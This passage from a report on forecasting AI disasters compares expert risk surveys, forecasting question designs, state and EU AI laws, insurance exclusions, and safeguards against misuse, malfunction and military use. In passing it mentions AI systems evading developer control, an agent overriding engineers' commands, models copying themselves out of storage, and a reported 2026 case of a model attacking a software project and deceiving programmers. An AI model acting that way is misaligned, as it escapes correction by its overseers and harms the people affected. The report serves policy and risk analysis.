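In the MIT study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If each of those 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. LEAP's answers imply about a 16% chance of its own harm event by 2031.

Some of the difference comes from assuming that the risks are independent, which Saeri and colleagues did not do. Suppose each of the 18 risks has a 1% chance under slow progress and a 19% chance under rapid progress, with both equally likely. Each risk still averages 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 57%, compared with 85% if the risks were independent. However strong the correlation, that chance can't be lower than the largest single risk, and the MIT average for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%.

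Definitions probably explain more. The MIT study counts environmental harm, unemployment and the concentration of power as separate risks, and few people would call any of them an "AI-driven event" of the kind LEAP asked about. The two categories closest to LEAP's event are weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%, and AI pursuing its own goals, at about 17%. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 34%. Those figures are also conditional on nobody taking further measures against AI risks, and LEAP did not ask its forecasters to assume this. With the MIT study's "pragmatic mitigations", the two figures fall to 12% and 9%, and the chance of at least one falls to 20%.

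That is close to 16%, so differences in what the panels were forecasting could account for most of the original 69-point gap. But the closeness is partly coincidence, because the 20% leaves out unreliable systems and failures among several agents, both of which could cause LEAP's event. LEAP's lower threshold for deaths should also make its figure the higher of the two. The panels therefore disagree about the same events by more than 4 points, though how much more is unknown.

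Asking about each risk separately could explain part of that disagreement. If this inflated each estimate by a factor of 1.64, as it did for the physicians, the corrected figure would be about 6% instead of 10%. The chance of at least one of 18 independent risks occurring would then be 68% instead of 85%. This is only an illustration, because the physicians judged mutually exclusive outcomes and the AI experts did not.

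The MIT severity scale may have added to the effect. With five levels of harm, an even spread would put 20% on catastrophe. By Clemen and Ulu's formula, an expert who believed a catastrophe had a 2% chance and gave that belief a weight of 0.7 would answer 7.4%. The average estimate for catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, even with mitigations. A pull towards 20% could explain this, but so could real concern about every risk. The scale also had no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose a level that was too low or too high.

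LEAP's yes-or-no format may pull answers towards 50%. To separate the effect of the method from that of the definitions, researchers would have to randomly assign experts from one panel to judge either the total or the parts for the same event.

### Why the mix of routes depends on the size of the disaster

Even a split that is exactly right at one death threshold can be wrong at another. The sizes of wars and epidemics have heavy-tailed distributions, so extremely large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. In a power law, which is a simple heavy-tailed distribution, the rate of events with at least *x* deaths is proportional to 1/*x*ᵃ. A smaller exponent *a* means a heavier tail.

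Suppose malfunction disasters with at least 100 deaths are nine times as common as misuse disasters of that size, but the exponent is 1 for malfunction and 0.5 for misuse. Raising the threshold a hundredfold, to 10,000 deaths, then makes malfunction disasters 100 times rarer but misuse disasters only ten times rarer. The table uses invented rates.

| Deaths | Malfunctions per 100,000 years | Misuse events per 100,000 years | Misuse share |
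|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| At least 10,000 | 180 | 200 | 53% |
| At least 1 million | 1.8 | 20 | 92% |

Misuse goes from a small part of the risk to nearly all of it, although nothing about the world has changed. Real disasters could follow a similar pattern, because pathogens can spread, while the damage from a crash or a power cut is usually limited.

A forecaster therefore shouldn't take each route's share from a question about 100 deaths and apply it to one about 1 million. Asking about each route at two or three thresholds would show how the shares differ. The exponents are hard to estimate because that requires several large events from each route, and there have been hardly any involving AI.

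### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried splitting a forecast by what happens first instead of by cause. Its *Conditional Trees* (2024) describes branching questions in which each answer changes the forecast for a final outcome. The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' minds about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their own forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

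A question is informative if its answer is uncertain and would move the forecast a long way. In the earlier example, learning whether progress is slow or rapid moves the forecast for each route from 12% to either 4% or 20%, a change of 8 points either way. Another question might have only a 5% chance of being answered Yes. A Yes would raise the forecast from 12% to 31%, and a No would lower it to 11%. The forecast could therefore move by as much as 19 points, but the expected change is only about 2 points.

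Forecasters could build a tree for AI disasters by first estimating the speed of progress and then estimating the risk from each route within each branch. This makes shared causes explicit, and forecasters can check the early branches years before any disaster. However, the 2024 study's result concerns how informative eight people expected the questions to be, and doesn't show that their final forecasts became more accurate. A tree with many branches also requires more judgements, each of which depends on how the question is worded.

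### Three ways to ask about routes

The simplest design asks a separate question about each route. Forecasters can then learn from a misuse disaster even if no malfunction disaster follows, and people who need only one route can use its figure directly. But as the physicians' answers suggest, forecasters may overestimate the probability of each route and may count disasters that involve more than one route twice. Calculating a total also requires an estimate of how likely it is that two routes both lead to a disaster.

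Another design is to ask forecasters for the total first and then have them divide it into shares that add up to 100%. This prevents double counting and keeps the split from inflating the total. But if forecasters don't see the list of routes until afterwards, they may forget one when estimating the total, as people did with the shortened fault tree. To measure this effect, researchers could show the list to a random half of the panel before asking for the total.

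Several disasters could happen, so a route's share needs a precise definition. The clearest is the probability that the first disaster comes by that route, given that at least one happens. Suppose the chance of at least one disaster is 60% and misuse has a 30% share. There is then an 18% chance that a disaster happens and the first one is caused by misuse. The chance of at least one misuse disaster is higher, because misuse could also cause a later one. It is about 24% if disasters occur independently at constant rates. Forecasters would learn nothing about the accuracy of their shares until a disaster happened.

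The third design adds an explicit share for mixed cases, along with one for disasters that nobody intended and in which no system malfunctioned. With a total of 20%, the answers might look like this:

| Route of the first disaster | Share | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse only | 30% | 6% |
| Military use only | 25% | 5% |
| Malfunction only | 25% | 5% |
| Mixed | 10% | 2% |
| None of these | 10% | 2% |

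The probability of misuse would be 6% if none of the mixed cases involved it and 8% if all of them did. Readers can see both figures, so they don't have to rely on a hidden decision about where mixed cases belong. One drawback is that listing extra categories leads forecasters to give each of them more probability, and "mixed" could become a place for any case they find hard to classify. Clear rules for cases such as hijacked agents would keep the mixed share small. This design is probably the best of the three for forecasting the total, because it doesn't add up inflated parts and it records the overlap. Separate questions are better for someone who needs the chance of at least one disaster from a particular route.

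## Which laws, insurance policies and safety decisions depend on the route?

AI developers in California have legal duties about some routes to disaster but not others. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law's findings mention catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", two of the three routes.

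The legal definition of a catastrophic risk is narrower than that phrase suggests. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, a frontier model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

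- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to it.

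The table applies the definition to invented disasters that each kill 200 people, assuming the AI is a frontier model. The verdicts are interpretations of the definition's wording.

| Disaster | Does it fit California's definition? |
|---|---|
| A terrorist releases a pathogen made with AI's help | Yes, if the help was expert-level and not available elsewhere |
| A criminal's agents lock a hospital chain's computers | Yes, if nobody meaningfully supervised the agents |
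| A grid agent misreads sensor data and cuts the power | Probably not: it commits no crime and evades nobody's control |
| A grid agent keeps reversing the engineers' commands | Yes: it evades its user's control |
| Five companies' agents disconnect their plants as designed | Probably not |
| A US missile hits a block of flats that AI marked as a target | No, if the strike was lawful or an officer properly reviewed the target |

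An ordinary malfunction can kill 200 people without meeting SB 53's definition. LEAP's forecasters rank errors in critical infrastructure among the most likely causes of a large AI disaster, so their 62% forecast probably includes many events that SB 53 does not cover.

Under the condition about oversight, an attack on hospitals by unsupervised AI agents would fall within the definition. The same attack might fall outside it if a criminal supervised the agents as closely as the operators did in the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic detected.

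Lawmakers changed the bill's scope during debate. An earlier threshold was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Late amendments added the exclusion for federal activity and limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, according to the committee's later analysis.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control qualifies if it injures even one person. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project in July 2026 probably would not have qualified, because it injured nobody and the model deceived outside programmers rather than its own developer.

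### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same threshold, types of conduct and exclusions as California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation in both states and up to $3 million for later violations in New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

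The EU divides the risks differently. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, names four systemic risks that developers must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents"
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

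The first of these combines misuse with accidents. The code sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar losses for a systemic risk, and developers must also consider other dangers, such as major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure. The code could therefore cover an AI agent that manages a power grid and misreads its sensors, although California's definition probably does not.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must keep assessing and reducing risk until every identified risk is acceptable. A low risk of cyberattacks can't make up for a high risk of loss of control, so a single figure for all risks would not be enough.

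These rules largely leave out military use. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the American state laws exclude lawful federal activity. A cyberattack by a foreign army could still meet the definitions in the state laws.

As of December 2026, California's law is in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted a similar law in July, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The European code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. Those obligations were already in force by 2025, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), published by the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the act lets the Commission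 enforce them from August 2026.

Federal law could still replace the state definitions. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would set national rules on catastrophic risk and incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

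### Who pays for the damage?

If a company's AI makes a mistake, the company's liability insurance may pay the people harmed. But the companies that trained, adapted and used the model may blame one another. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports that experts at a December 2025 meeting said confidentiality clauses usually prevent these companies from seeing one another's data. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove their case, but withdrew it in early 2025. New York's RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue.

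If a criminal uses AI to attack a company, the company's cyber insurance usually pays for lost income and repairs, up to the policy's limit. Coverage has traditionally not depended on whether the criminal broke in by hand or with an automated tool.

If a state carries out an attack, the insurer may refuse to pay because of a war exclusion. Insurers exclude war because it can damage more clients at once than they could pay. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, and insurers cited an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, finding that the exclusion required military action, and Merck and the remaining insurers settled in 2024.

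Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required more specific wording in new and renewed cyber policies. They must exclude at least state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's security or its ability to function, and they must set out how to decide whether a state was responsible. That decision can take a long time. For example, the US and British governments took more than seven months to publicly blame Russia's military for the NotPetya cyberattack.

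Insurers have also begun to exclude AI itself. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion of claims arising from anyone's use of AI, for several kinds of liability policy, including those that protect company directors. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI under general liability policies. Neither wording depends on whether anybody intended the harm.

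Some insurers do cover AI malfunctions. In 2025, Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, that pay for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Insurers worry more about one fault that affects many clients. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million to $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

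### One loss of $2 billion under two policies

Suppose 200 fuel distributors in one country use the same scheduling software. Someone or something wipes its database, deliveries stop for two weeks, and each distributor loses $10 million, a total of $2 billion. Each has a $10 million cyber policy that covers both attacks and accidental failures but has the Lloyd's war exclusion.

The policy also has an AI exclusion. A narrow version excludes only mistakes by AI that the client or its suppliers run, while a broad version excludes any loss in which AI played a part.

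| What wiped the database | Route | Paid with the narrow exclusion | Paid with the broad exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals' AI agents | Misuse | $2 billion | Nothing |
| The software company's own agent, by mistake | Malfunction | Nothing | Nothing |
| A foreign army's AI agents | Military use | Nothing | Nothing |

The war exclusion applies to the army's attack because two weeks without fuel would significantly impair the country's ability to function. If the same army had attacked 200 toy shops, the exclusion might not apply and the insurers might have to pay.

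The route also determines what the narrow policy should cost. Suppose the yearly chance of such a loss is 0.5% from criminals, 0.3% from malfunction and 0.2% from a foreign army, or 1% in total. The insurer should expect to pay each distributor an average of $50,000 a year (0.5% of $10 million). An insurer that knew only the total would expect to pay $100,000 and could lose clients to a cheaper competitor. If the chance from criminals then fell to 0.1% and the chance from malfunction rose to 0.7%, the total would stay at 1% but the expected payment would drop to $10,000.

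Under the broad exclusion, the insurer pays nothing in any of these cases, so it doesn't need to know which route caused the loss. It still has to show that AI was involved, which may be difficult if a criminal leaves few traces. A hijacked agent could lead to a dispute even under the narrow exclusion, because the distributors would call the event an attack and the insurer might call it an AI mistake.

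### Which safeguards work against which route

Some safeguards work against one route and do little about the others. A model that refuses to help with a pathogen can still misread a power grid's sensors. Experts expected checks on people who order DNA to help reduce the risk of an epidemic, but those checks would not prevent a bad missile strike.

| Safeguard | Misuse | Malfunction | Military use |
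|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | Yes | Little | Little, if the army has its own model |
| Screening users | Yes | Little | Little, if the army has its own model |
| Protecting model weights | Yes | Yes, if a model tries to copy itself | Yes, if a foreign army tries to steal them |
| Testing for errors | Little | Yes | Yes, against wrong targets |
| Staged deployment | Some | Yes | Some |
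| Human review of the AI's actions | Little, if the attacker runs the AI | Yes | Yes |
| Rules of engagement and treaties | Little | Little | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Some, where secrecy allows |
| Emergency planning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Screening users limits the most dangerous abilities to people with a good reason to have them, such as known security researchers. This only works if developers protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, because a thief who has them can run the model without any screening or filters. Under the EU code, one kind of attacker that developers should guard against is roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A foreign army could spend far more. The code's definition of insider threats also includes AI models that copy themselves out of secure storage,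 so the same security measures can help against loss of control.

Staged deployment means releasing a system to a few users first, so that faults show up before they can affect everyone. Human review works only if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree, which the staff who checked the Minab target may have lacked. Rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force, could have required a recent image of every building before a strike. Treaties work more slowly and depend on states complying.

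A developer that can't afford every safeguard may need to know how its risk divides between misuse and malfunction. Suppose its models have an 8% chance of contributing to a disaster, all from these two routes. Better filters would halve the misuse risk, while a slower release with closer monitoring would cut both risks by a quarter. The slower release removes 2 percentage points whatever the split. The filters remove 3 points if misuse accounts for 6 of the 8, but only 1 point if it accounts for 2. The filters are therefore better only if misuse makes up more than half of the risk. If every credible estimate of that share lies between 60% and 90%, the filters are the better choice, and a more exact estimate would not change the decision.

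### When the total may be enough

A hospital needs backup generators whether a hacker, a faulty AI agent or a missile cuts its power. Emergency agencies call this kind of preparation all-hazards planning. An official deciding how many generators to buy may need to know only the total chance of a long blackout, not how much of that chance comes from misuse.

Regulators who collect incident reports have a similar reason not to separate the routes too early. In a discussion summarised by The Future Society, experts pointed out that some definitions of an "AI incident" include deliberate misuse, while others cover only accidents and malfunctions. The summary recommends broad definitions based on harm, with stricter duties for more severe incidents, so that a company can report a disaster before anyone knows the cause. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's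 law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. A rule that covered only one route would gather less evidence.

Planners need to know what kind of harm to expect, because blackouts and epidemics require different preparations. The kind of harm is separate from the route, since misuse and malfunction can both cause a blackout. But the route can also affect how severe the blackout is. A faulty AI agent may fail on any night of the year, while an attacker can wait for the coldest night and also disable the backup generators. A planner who assumed that blackouts happen at random might buy enough generators but leave their controls connected to the network the attacker had already entered. Disconnecting the controls is cheap enough to be worth doing even without a forecast of how likely an attack is.
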